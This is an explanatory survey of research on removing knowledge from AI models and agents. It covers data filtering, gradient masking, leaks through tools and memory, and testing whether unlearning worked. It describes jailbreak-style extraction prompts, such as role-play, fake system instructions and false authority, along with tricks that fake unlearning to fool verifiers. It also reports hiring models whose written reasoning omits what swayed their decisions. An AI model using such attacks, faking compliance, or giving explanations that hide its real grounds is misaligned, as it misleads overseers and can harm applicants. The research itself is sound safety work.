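Several leading companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, say they filter their training data for safety, but they have published little about how. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote in the documentation for its open-weight model that it filtered out harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", reusing filters it already had. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about this stage of training because of competition and the risk of copyright claims. Outsiders can't tell from such statements how much text a company removed or whether the model knows less as a result.

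In an Anthropic experiment, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on the rest. They report a 33% reduction in harmful capability, measured as accuracy above chance. Accuracy itself fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The unfiltered model was less than nine points above chance, so the experiment is weak evidence about models that know the subject well.

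Companies may be able to filter out individual tokens instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that this cuts unwanted abilities just as much and does less damage to the wanted ones. A company could remove the seven digits of Nora's number and keep the rest of the tennis club's page.

### When anyone can download the model

The case for leaving material out of training is strongest when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer can't recall the copies if it discovers a mistake. Refusals and unlearning come with the download, but a user can undo them with a little fine-tuning, leaving whatever the model learned in training.

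EleutherAI, the research group that led the project, argues in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to help with a subject it knows nothing about. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that open models are only six to twelve months behind closed ones, which makes the matter fairly urgent. Knowledge that one company keeps behind filters could be in a freely downloadable model within a year.

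Leaving the material out doesn't make a published model permanently safe, since users can still supply it by fine-tuning or in a prompt. O'Brien has warned separately that companies may be treating filtering as a robust solution, and that even aggressive filtering won't stay effective as models improve.

### Knowledge a developer can cut out

Filters miss some unwanted material, and the model learns from what they miss. Some researchers therefore leave the material in and control which weights learn from it, so that they can delete those weights later. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) tried this on a model with 700 million weights. They picked 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", and directed what the model learned from them into a small reserved part of its first eight layers. Then they deleted that part and retrained the model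 on some virology text to see whether the knowledge would come back. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, was still 0.182 higher than normal on hazardous biology but only 0.032 higher on general text.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed this into selective gradient masking, in work for Anthropic's fellowship programme. The training treats each text according to its label:

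- For text labelled as unwanted, the model uses all its weights to make predictions, but only the reserved weights change.
- For text labelled as wanted, the reserved weights are switched off, so the others learn to manage without them.
- Unlabelled text changes all the weights in the usual way.

At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed biology like this. They then measured how much biology text each altered model needed before it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything:

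| Method | Biology text needed, in tokens |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Masking was as durable as the stricter filter and kept more of the model's knowledge of medicine and chemistry, but it slowed general learning by about 6%.

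Its main advantage is that it tolerates bad labels. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish stories, leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. They then deleted the weights reserved for Spanish. The model was left knowing about as much Spanish as one trained normally on 965,000 tokens, under 1% of the unlabelled amount. This seems to happen because once the reserved weights specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes those weights too. The leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights, but even the largest is too small for a meaningful test on dangerous questions, so the evidence consists of prediction errors.

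A July 2026 follow-up, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues), scaled up to a model with 5 billion weights. The model has separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model. Five of these versions performed similarly to five models trained on filtered data, for a fifth of the training cost.

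The researchers score a model by how far through training an ordinary model was when it predicted the same text equally well, so lower scores mean more thorough removal. When half the training data had no labels, their method scored 0.60 on the removed subjects and filtering scored 0.85. Even 0.60 is far from zero, probably because predicting a virology paper mostly involves predicting English. They also tested whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge, but used only about half a million tokens, far fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

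All of these methods require planning before training starts. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move knowledge within models that were already trained. They used mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and send each token to a few of them. They added eight new experts to every layer, trained the model so that hazardous text changed only those experts, then deleted them and used a small amount of RMU to clean up what remained. With Alibaba's Qwen3.5, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 32.4% on hazardous biology and from 82.4% to 77.2% on general knowledge.

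After further training on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, the hazardous score rose to 42.8%. A model treated with RMU alone went from 44.1% back up to 78.3%. The comparison is tilted in the new method's favor, because Jin and colleagues kept the extra experts attached during the further training to absorb anything hazardous, then deleted them. The public version lacks those experts, so the 42.8% doesn't measure how well it would resist a user's own fine-tuning. The result also varied between models. In another model, Intern-S2, the hazardous score rose from 29.6% to 55.0%.

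### Drawing Mickey Mouse without the cartoons

CommonCanvas is the best-known model that can produce what its developers left out. This image generator draws Mickey Mouse although it was trained only on openly licensed pictures. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), its developers collected about 70 million such pictures, less than 3% of the size of LAION, the scraped collection that similar models use. People rated the largest CommonCanvas model about as good as Stable Diffusion 2. CommonCanvas is roughly what a developer would get by retraining an image generator without any unlicensed cartoons, yet Alkhatib and colleagues also got it to draw SpongeBob, Spider-Man, Darth Vader and Iron Man.

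Alkhatib and colleagues conclude that retraining is the wrong standard. They argue that the data was already clean and left nothing to unlearn, so developers should instead guarantee what a model outputs. But the data was clean only in the sense that every file had a suitable licence. It still included people's own photographs of Mickey Mouse. Removing every such photograph might well stop the model from drawing him, though it would also remove many harmless holiday pictures. CommonCanvas is therefore good evidence that licences are a poor guide to what a model will learn, but weaker evidence that models can draw things absent from their training data.

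*Opt-In Art* (2024) describes an image generator trained on photographs, with artworks filtered out as far as possible. The generator could still learn an artist's style from a few examples. The filter removed most of the art but not all of it. In a sample of 10,000 images, 315 contained some art before filtering and 72 still contained some afterwards, such as a tapestry or a logo in the background.

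### Where to draw the line in science

A developer who wants to keep dangerous science out of a model has to decide how much related knowledge to remove. Bogen and colleagues accept that some items, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, could be removed from the training data. But a capable model could work out formulas for toxic molecules from high-school chemistry, and removing all of that chemistry would make the model useless for most of science.

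Any filter will also remove some harmless text. Shilov and colleagues note that when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. The drop in performance is mostly on subjects close to the hazardous one. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, biology and health made up 15% of the general knowledge questions but accounted for 57 to 75% of the drop in the score.

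Training methods can reduce this damage to some extent. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) describes six models trained with selective gradient masking for anywhere from none to all of the training steps, which separated biology from other knowledge to different degrees. Removing biology harmed other abilities more in the models where biology was more mixed with other knowledge. But Roland and colleagues warn that where a dangerous ability largely overlaps with a useful one, it may be impossible for any method to separate them.

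O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could train a model without the dangerous material and let trusted users connect the model to a database of that material, since it can use facts it reads in a prompt. A developer that publishes its weights can't vet the people who download them, so it has to make a single decision for everyone about what to leave out.

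## What can an agent do with knowledge it is not allowed to state?

An agent, an AI system that uses tools such as search, code and email, can act on a fact without stating it. A filter on the agent's final answer doesn't check the steps that lead to the answer, and some of the agent's choices, such as whom to invite to an interview, don't involve stating any fact. Removing the fact from the model's weights is also less effective than it would be for a chatbot without tools, because the agent may be able to look the fact up.

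### Beyond the final answer

Suppose a developer uses a blocklist to filter Nora Vance's phone number out of an agent's replies, and a neighbour asks the agent to text her that her dog has turned up. The agent remembers the number or finds it on the tennis club's page, passes it to the program that sends texts, and tells the neighbour that it has texted her. The reply doesn't include the number, so the filter doesn't block it. Nora would probably be glad to get this text, but the agent could just as easily have put her number in a spreadsheet and shared it with everyone on her street.

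*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) lists seven places where a system of agents can expose private information: the final answer, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool results, shared memory, logs, and files the agents create. The researchers measured three of these in systems where one agent assigns work to others, giving the agents private records and 1,000 tasks from healthcare, finance, law and business. Private information that a task didn't require appeared in 27.2% of final answers, 46.7% of shared memories and 68.8% of messages between agents. In one healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent wrote an appointment confirmation with no unnecessary private information but sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent.

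When a single agent did the work, 43.2% of its final answers leaked private information. A company that checked only final answers would therefore have concluded that splitting the work among several agents improved privacy. The comparison needs care because El Yagoubi and colleagues count needless sharing inside the system as a leak even if no outsider reads it, the models are now old, and the private information came from the records, not from the weights. The figures are good evidence of where information travels but little evidence of how much harm follows.

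A developer can filter the other channels too. A program can check a tool call for Nora's number as easily as it checks a reply, but texting her requires the number, so the filter must also check who will receive it. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, mention systems that enforce such limits from outside the model by controlling what an agent may do and where information may flow. These systems can catch information only if it passes through a channel in a recognisable form. Bogen and colleagues point out that suppressing outputs can't control what people later do with them, and an agent may use the information before it produces any output.

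### A ranking that states nothing

Suppose an employer has an agent rank 20 applicants for a bookkeeping job. One of them, Martin Oakes, was convicted of theft 15 years ago. The developer has agreed to hide the conviction, and a filter blocks any answer that mentions it. The agent ranks Martin eleventh and explains that other applicants have more recent experience, which is true. But he would have come fourth with the same CV under a different name, because the filter doesn't stop the agent from using the conviction to rank him.

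The conviction could have affected the ranking in at least three ways. The model may have learned about it in training. The agent may have searched for Martin's name and found an old newspaper report. Or, when he applied for an earlier vacancy, the agent may have saved a note that he was unsuitable for jobs involving money.

Recall from training is probably the least likely of these for someone like Martin, because a minor conviction may appear on only a few pages. A web search can find the conviction from a single page, unless the search engine has delisted that page for his name.

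Hiring software of this general kind is already widely used. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that virtually all Fortune 500 companies use Workday's AI screening software. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

### Do models act on facts they leave out?

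In their work on hidden knowledge, Gekhman and colleagues show that a model can hold a fact it practically never states. They asked Google's Gemma which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo Buses" almost none, but a classifier that read the model's internal activity ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

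To use this hidden knowledge, the researchers also had each model answer every question 1,000 times and let the classifier pick the best answer, which raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. So a program attached to a model can use facts that the model fails to state. The experiment doesn't test whether the model uses such facts in its own decisions.

Cywiński and colleagues' model clearly used the user's sex while denying that it knew it, but they had trained it to behave that way. Studies of two-step questions test something closer to ordinary behaviour. Suppose a model has learned that B is A's father and that C was B's teacher. To say immediately who taught A's father, it has to identify B without writing the name down. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) reports evidence that, on similar puzzles, Gemma-2-27B first forms an internal representation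 of the unstated link and then uses it to reach the answer.

Models are unreliable at combining facts they know without writing out the steps. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier studies in which models knew both facts but could not combine them, sometimes because they found the link and then failed to use it. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that models can learn to do this, but only with lots of training data. To mark Martin down from memory, an agent would have to connect his name to the conviction, and the conviction to doubts about trusting him with money. But agents often write working notes, which make such connections easier, and a filter on the final answer doesn't check the notes.

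In the experiment closest to Martin's case, Wang and Song (2026, *When the Text Is Silent*) gave three commercial models short profiles of job applicants and asked them to rate each applicant's suitability for leadership from 1 to 10, based only on the profile. When a profile described only hobbies, putting a famous person's name on it raised the rating by 0.22 points with GPT-5.6 Luna and by 0.28 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. These increases are small, and Wang and Song report one for only two of the three models.

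They also had the models label a person's occupation, age and country using only a short text. When the text contradicted what a model remembered about a famous namesake, all three models followed the text. When the text didn't mention an occupation, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the famous person's occupation 17 percentage points more often for the namesake than for someone with an unrelated, made-up name. Promising a bonus for definite answers made such errors more common. This is bad for Martin, because a CV leaves out a conviction without contradicting it.

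Other studies show that models' explanations are a poor guide to what affected a hiring decision. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) varied the race or sex that a CV suggested and found that interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. They examined 63 CVs for which this change alone reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and the model's written reasoning didn't mention race or sex for any of them.

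*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) tested seven models and found that factors the models rarely mentioned shifted hiring decisions by about 3 to 5 points. It found the same pattern in loan decisions. Given two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and rejected the other, citing the applicant's debts, which were the same in both.

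Together, these studies are good evidence that models act on things they don't mention. But none of them tested a hidden fact about a private individual, and there seems to be no published experiment on criminal records. An agent could plausibly mark Martin down because of something in its weights, but this is unproven.

### What would change the ranking?

The right measure depends on how the conviction reaches the agent. The entries in this table are based on how each measure works, not on an experiment.

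| Measure | Conviction is in the weights | Agent finds it on the web | Agent has a note in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on the final answer | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Blocking searches about applicants | No effect | Keeps it out | No effect |
| Deleting the note and anything based on it | No effect | No effect | Keeps it out |
| Unlearning | May weaken its influence | No effect | No effect |
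| Retraining without the newspaper reports | Keeps it out | No effect | No effect |
| Replacing the name with a code | Usually keeps it out | Usually keeps it out | Usually keeps it out |

Replacing the name is easy and works against all three, provided that another program does it before the agent receives the application. In Wang and Song's labelling task, it eliminated the errors caused by memory. But the rest of the CV can still identify the applicant. An unusual employer and a few dates might be enough to identify Martin, just as the town, the year and the office were enough to identify the novelist. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured anonymised CVs that mentioned a historically Black university, so other details can still suggest some of what a name would have.

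The employer could also instruct the agent to judge applicants only by their CVs. Wang and Song added a sentence saying that the person might share a name with a public figure but was not that figure, and this worked as well as removing the name. Both measures made the models somewhat worse at labelling gender. Karvonen and Marks found that warnings against discrimination worked in simple tests, but large differences appeared once they added a real company's description of its culture or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An instruction that works in a developer's test may therefore fail in an employer's much longer prompt.

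Karvonen and Marks got better results by editing the models' activations. They found a direction $u$ that separates, say, applications with male names from those with female names, and a midpoint $m$ between the two groups' average positions along it. They then replaced each activation $v$ with

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - m)\,u$$

The term $v \cdot u$ measures how far an activation lies along the direction. After the change, this value is $m$ for every applicant, so the model can no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart. The remaining differences in interview rates were below 2.5 points and usually below 1. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

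In Martin's case, a developer would have to find a direction for having a criminal record, and it isn't clear that any such direction would cover a remembered fact about a single person. The edit might also make the agent ignore convictions for jobs where employers must check for them, such as work with children.

### Testing with and without the name

The agent's explanation won't settle whether the conviction affected Martin's ranking, but an experiment might:

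1. Copy his application several times and change only the name. Wang and Song used four kinds of substitute: the same first name with another surname, the same surname with another first name, a name one letter off, and an unrelated name that suggested the same sex and region. These help separate the effect of being Martin Oakes from the effect of having a name like his.
2. Put each copy, one at a time, among the same 19 other applicants and have the agent rank them. Repeat this with the applicants in different orders and for many vacancies.
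3. Subtract his average rank under the substitute names from his average rank under his own name. If the result is clearly above zero, his name is pushing him down the list.
4. Repeat the test with web search switched off, and then with memory switched off as well. If the difference disappears at one of these steps, that channel was probably responsible.

The number of repetitions matters because the effects may be small. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models pairs of CVs that were identical except for the name, one typical of Black Americans and one of White Americans, and asked for a yes or no. They had 24,024 pairs for each model. Only the pairs with different decisions carry information. If the first name alone gets a yes in $a$ pairs and the second name alone in $c$ pairs, McNemar's test calculates

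$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|a - c| - 1)^2}{a + c}$$

If names made no difference, a value above 3.84 would occur only about 5% of the time. With GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, only the White name succeeded in 953 pairs and only the Black name in 443, which gives a value of about 186. Yet the gap in success rates was only 2.12 percentage points, and a test with 100 pairs would probably have missed it. Newer models had either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3 points in favour of Black names. GPT-5.4-mini had no measurable gap by race or sex.

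A name test can also mislead. If the agent can search the web, it may find nothing under a made-up name and might hold that against the applicant. If it recognises Martin by his old employer, it will mark down every copy of his CV, whatever name is on it, and the test will show no difference. Even a clear difference wouldn't prove that Martin's conviction caused it, since the agent might have found something else about him. To show that convictions were the cause, a tester would need to compare many people who have them with people who don't but who appear online about as often.

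### Knowledge that returns through the prompt

An agent can also regain knowledge that a developer has removed from its weights. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) uses its title as the term for cases in which a prompt supplies knowledge that a model has lost or never had.

Their main example is a model that must not reason about tigers. The developer removes the concept perfectly, but the model still has the concepts of a cat, of being big and of having stripes, and it needs the last two to understand zebras. A user who describes a tiger as a big, striped cat gives the model everything it needs to discuss tigers again. If $M$ is the original model, $\hat{M}$ the altered one and $x$ a question about tigers, then

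$$\hat{M}(\text{description} + x) \approx M(x)$$

The developer could prevent this by removing knowledge of stripes as well, but then the model would get worse at tasks involving zebras. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that even perfect removal has to be combined with filters that check for attempts to reintroduce the knowledge, and they expect these filters to be imperfect. They also note that a malicious user can learn from a refusal which recipes are dangerous.

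The paper offers an argument but no experiments. A natural objection is that a user who can describe the forbidden thing already knows most of what matters. This is a good objection for a chatbot that answers only from its weights, but a much weaker one for an agent with web search, which can find the description itself, just as it could find the abstracts that got around the data filtering in *Deep Ignorance*.

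Shumailov and colleagues leave privacy out of their argument, and removal does work differently for private information. An agent has to find the digits of Nora's phone number somewhere, so removing them from the weights protects her if the agent can't access the tennis club's page or a copy of it.

### Looking it up again

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, measured how much unlearned knowledge an agent can recover. They used the unlearning method NPO to make two small Qwen models, with 4 billion and 7 billion weights, forget facts about famous people or about the Harry Potter books. They tested the models with and without tools such as web search. In the table, a higher score means the replies contain more of the supposedly forgotten answers. Scores for people can't be compared with scores for books.

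| Model | Famous people, 4B model | Harry Potter, 4B model | Harry Potter, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no tools | 57.7 | 37.9 | 17.7 |
| Original, with tools | 74.6 | 43.3 | 34.9 |
| Unlearned, no tools | 44.6 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| Unlearned, with tools | 68.6 | 29.8 | 32.9 |
| Unlearned and trained not to look things up, with tools | 47.5 | 15.8 | 22.4 |

With tools, the unlearned model stated more facts about the famous people than the original model did from memory. Unlearning also generally made the agents use tools more often on questions about the forgotten material.

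The last row shows the researchers' remedy, which was to train the unlearned model with simulated tools while a second language model scored everything it did. On forbidden questions, the model gained 1 point for a safe refusal, lost half a point for searching for the answer without revealing it, and lost 2 points for revealing it. On other questions, it gained points for correct answers and lost them for needless refusals. The training removed much of what tools had added to the scores, though they stayed above those of the unlearned models without tools. On the famous people, the model's score for related facts it was supposed to keep fell from 60.6 to 55.8.

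This remedy is suppression, because the model has to recognise a topic to avoid looking it up, so the new weights presumably encode which people or books are off limits. Chen and colleagues designed the remedy for developers who publish a model and can't control which tools other people connect to it. A company that runs its own agent can more simply filter the search results before the model reads them.

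If an agent looks up Nora's number after the model has forgotten it, the agent has failed if she wanted the whole system to stop giving the number out, but not if she only wanted it out of the model. Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction. They don't object to an agent quoting a source unless the request was that the content not be disclosed.

Lin and colleagues got a very different result with invented authors and two models of 8 billion weights each. Giving their unlearned models a search tool lowered the average score on the forgotten authors from 29.7 to 12.9, but it also lowered the score on the authors to be kept from 34.9 to 17.3. One model returned nothing in up to 58% of cases. The agents seem to have been bad at using the tool, so these results are little evidence that they couldn't recover the facts. Both studies used small models that answered short questions. There is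 still little direct evidence about large current models doing real work with tools.

### Deleting from an agent's memory

Many agents also keep a long-term memory, a store of notes outside the model that they search when a new task begins. Unlike weights, these notes are separate records that somebody can find and delete. But agents rewrite their notes. After the earlier vacancy, the agent may have condensed its note about Martin into a summary of all the applicants, and then drawn a general lesson about hiring bookkeepers. If the employer deletes only the original note, the summary still contains the conviction.

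Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, propose keeping a record of which notes each summary or lesson came from. A deletion then goes like this:

1. The system puts the note on a blocklist at once, so that no search of the memory returns it.
2. It follows the links from the note to everything the agent derived from it.
3. It deletes the items that depend only on that note. Where an item also draws on other notes, the system keeps it, and it marks the agent's lessons as outdated.
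4. It deletes the note itself, along with its entry in the search index.
5. It then trains the model so that its answers about the forgotten material become uninformative.

In tests on medical exam questions, Wang and colleagues report that this reduced traces of the targeted information in both memory and weights, with limited damage to other knowledge. The third step looks like the weak point. A summary of 20 applicants draws on 20 notes, so it would remain after Martin's note was deleted, and it would still mention his conviction unless somebody rewrote it. Their formal definition avoids this by deleting everything derived from the note, but then the agent also loses the summary's information about the other 19 applicants.

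The order of the steps matters because information can flow both ways between memory and weights, which Wang and colleagues call backflow. If the conviction is still in memory while the developer alters the weights, the agent may retrieve it and the training may put it back into the model. If the developer cleans only the memory, the agent could use the conviction still in the weights to write the same note again the next time Martin applies.

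Lin and colleagues also tested memory and concluded that it can restore forgotten answers. With one unlearning method, adding a memory raised the score on the forgotten authors from 16.8 to 30.1. But they state that the memory contained no record of those authors, so it can't have supplied the facts. Its notes about other authors may have helped the model guess, or may just have led it to word its answers more like the correct ones. A better test would store the forgotten facts in the memory, delete them along with everything derived from them, and check whether the agent could still answer.

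## How can an outsider check what a model still knows?

An outsider can show that a model still knows something by getting the model to produce it, but there is no equally direct way to show that a model has forgotten. A test that finds nothing only puts an upper bound on how often the model reveals the information, and only for questions like those in the test. Access to the weights and training records makes a check much stronger, but the developer controls both. Even the complete weights can't prove that a model never trained on something.

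### What each kind of access allows

| Access | What a tester can do | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries alone | Ask for the material in many ways and count the leaks | Whether the model has lost the material or a filter is blocking it |
| Internal activity | Compare how the old and new models process the same text | Whether the change would survive retraining |
| Weights | Run the model without filters, retrain it, round the weights | Whether a stronger attack would succeed |
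| Training records | Search for copies of the material | Whether the records are complete and genuine |

A developer can pass a query-based test while leaving most or all of the model as it was. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) presents two tricks that do this for image classifiers. One retrains only the model's last step, which turns its internal activity into an answer. The other leaves the model unchanged and keeps a list of the images it should have forgotten. When a tester submits an image on the list, the system returns scores borrowed from similar images that the model never trained on. The two tricks fooled output-based checks 97 to 98% of the time.

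Their remedy is to compare the internal activity of the original and altered models and check that it has changed more for the forgotten images than for others. This caught over 99% of the fakes. But the tester needs both models and has to trust that the activity readings are genuine. The experiments also didn't include language models.

Outsiders can learn more about what a model still knows if they have access to its weights. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Anthropic research on 23 models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. When asked to choose a letter from A to D, some scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. The researchers then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. By this measure, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most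 of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

Each model had about 460,000 neurons, the small computing units inside it. In several models, resetting a few dozen neurons to their earlier state restored some of the right answers. An outsider could repeat this experiment only if the developer handed over both the original and the altered model.

### Guessing whether a record was in the training data

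A tester who can't see the training records can try membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a particular record. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) did this using only queries to the model. They trained a second model to recognise how the first model's predictions on its training records differed from its predictions on other records.

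A simpler version relies on models' tendency to give higher probabilities to text they have trained on. A tester could measure the probability a model gives to the tennis club's contact list and conclude that the model trained on the list if the probability is above some threshold.

But some text is easy to predict even for a model that never trained on it. To measure the method's false positive rate, the tester would have to run it on models just like this one that never trained on the page. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that outsiders can't do this, because they don't know exactly what is in the training set and can't retrain a large model. The false positive rate is therefore unknown, which makes a positive result poor evidence in a lawsuit.

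Near copies make this worse. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that the attacks often flag records that merely resemble training records. Suppose a developer removed the tennis club's page at Nora Vance's request but missed the directory site's copy. Membership inference might flag the club's page because of that copy, and Nora might accuse the developer of ignoring her request. The developer could correctly answer that the method often makes this mistake.

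Zhang, Das and colleagues recommend extraction, watermarked data and canaries as sounder proof. Canaries are unusual strings planted in a text before anyone trains a model on it. For example, the tennis club could put a random ten-digit code on its page. If a model gave that code a higher probability than 999 other codes chosen in the same way, there would be only a one in 1,000 chance of that happening had the model never trained on the code. But the club has to plant the code before training, and a model could lose the code while keeping Nora's number.

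### What a clean test is worth

Suppose a tester asks a chatbot 300 independent questions meant to bring out Nora's number, and the number never appears. If $p$ is the true leak rate, the chance of such a clean result is

$$(1-p)^{300}$$

With $p$ at 1%, this comes to 4.9%, so the tester can be 95% confident that the leak rate is below about 1%. For a different number of questions, the 95% confidence limit is roughly 3 divided by that number.

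A limit of 1% still allows up to 10,000 leaks a day if users ask a million such questions a day. To lower the limit to one in a million, the tester would need to ask about 3 million questions without a single leak.

The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. Thirty rewordings of each of ten questions provide much less evidence than 300 separate questions, because a model that resists one wording will probably resist similar ones. The limit also covers only the kind of question the tester asked, and someone who wants the number will look for kinds the tester didn't think of.

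### High scores and frequent leaks

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft measured how much the kind of question matters when checking what a model still knows. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on questions and answers about 200 fictional authors, then used six methods to try to make it forget some of the authors. Two of the methods work through the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. The other four fine-tune the model: NPO, SimNPO (a simplified version of NPO), RMU, and AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers.

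The standard score, forget quality, measures how closely the model's behaviour on questions about the authors it was meant to forget resembles that of a model that never trained on those authors. A score near 1 is best. With two authors to forget, the prompt-based methods scored 0.27 and 0.41, and with 20 authors their scores fell almost to zero. The researchers therefore attacked only the four fine-tuned models.

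A second language model wrote the attacks from 40 questions about the two authors, using eight styles of prompt, such as role-play, false claims of authority and fake system instructions. When an attack failed, this model rewrote the prompt and tried again. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success.

| Method | Forget quality | Average attack success | Success with direct questions | Success with multiple choice |
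|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 77.5% | 47.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 80.0% | 45.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 82.5% | 70.0% |
| No unlearning | not applicable | 87.5% | not reported | not reported |

The direct questions barely counted as attacks. One was just an instruction to answer "based on your training data" and give the full facts.

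These success rates probably overstate what the models remembered. When the researchers checked ten replies by hand, they found that the judge had scored seven correctly. It had counted one reply as a clear leak even though the reply described the author's parents as an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer. It had also narrowly failed to count a real leak.

The study also doesn't report how often the attacks appear to succeed against a model that never trained on the fictional authors, although forget quality already relies on such a model. Some answers are easy to guess. In the paper's main example, an attack on the SimNPO model produced the answer that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which could be guessed from the name.

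Other replies can't be guesses. The AltPO model stated, in almost exactly the words of the training data, that the same author had won the Prix Goncourt. The study is therefore good evidence that simple prompting can extract facts from a model that scores above 0.9, but weaker evidence that it extracts three-quarters of them.

Translating the questions had much less effect. The researchers asked the 40 questions in seven languages without any attack, and 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) counted as leaks. This figure isn't comparable with the others, because a reply counted as a leak only if it shared enough words with the correct answer. If that answer was in English, the measure would miss most correct replies in Arabic or Hindi. The leak rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, which fits this explanation. Even if the zeros are right, finding no leaks on 40 questions only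 rules out leak rates above about 7%.

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that other studies found unlearning in one language often fails to carry over to others.

### Asking indirectly

A tester can also avoid the forgotten name. Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, first question a model before unlearning to find out what it knows and how the facts connect. From this they automatically build test questions of increasing difficulty. In Nora's case, these might be:

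- a direct question: "What is Nora Vance's phone number?"
- an alias: "What is N. Vance's phone number?"
- a question with two steps: "What number should I call to reach the owner of the terrier lost by the canal?"

One study found that aliases and multi-step questions can bring back facts that a model no longer gives when asked directly. Multi-step questions in particular exposed failures that other benchmarks had missed. Measurements of the models' internal activity suggest this happens because direct questions mostly follow a main route through the model, which unlearning disrupts, while multi-step questions often take other routes that it leaves intact.

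*ShadowBench* (2026) describes a test on a model trained to forget Elon Musk. After one round of training, scores based on word overlap fell sharply, which suggested that the model had forgotten him. But it still identified him when answering indirect questions, and stopped only once the training had damaged its general abilities.

The evidence on aliases is mixed. In *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024), most unlearning methods remained effective when the questions used aliases. Some of those aliases also appeared in the documents used for unlearning, which may have helped the methods.

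A correct answer to an indirect question doesn't always mean that unlearning failed. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) shows that related facts left in a model can be used to infer the forgotten one. A model retrained without the forgotten fact might make the same inference.

### When the test supplies the answer

Some tests make unlearning look less effective than it is. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that an attack can teach a model answers that then look like knowledge it had retained.

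One of their examples is an earlier attack that searched for a string of 100 tokens to put in front of every question. With the string in place, an unlearned model got nearly 55% of about 1,300 hazardous biology questions right. Each question had four options, so an answer carries 2 bits of information, and the answers to 55% of the questions come to

$$1{,}300 \times 2 \times 0.55 = 1{,}430 \text{ bits}$$

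The attack chose each token from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so the string could carry

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

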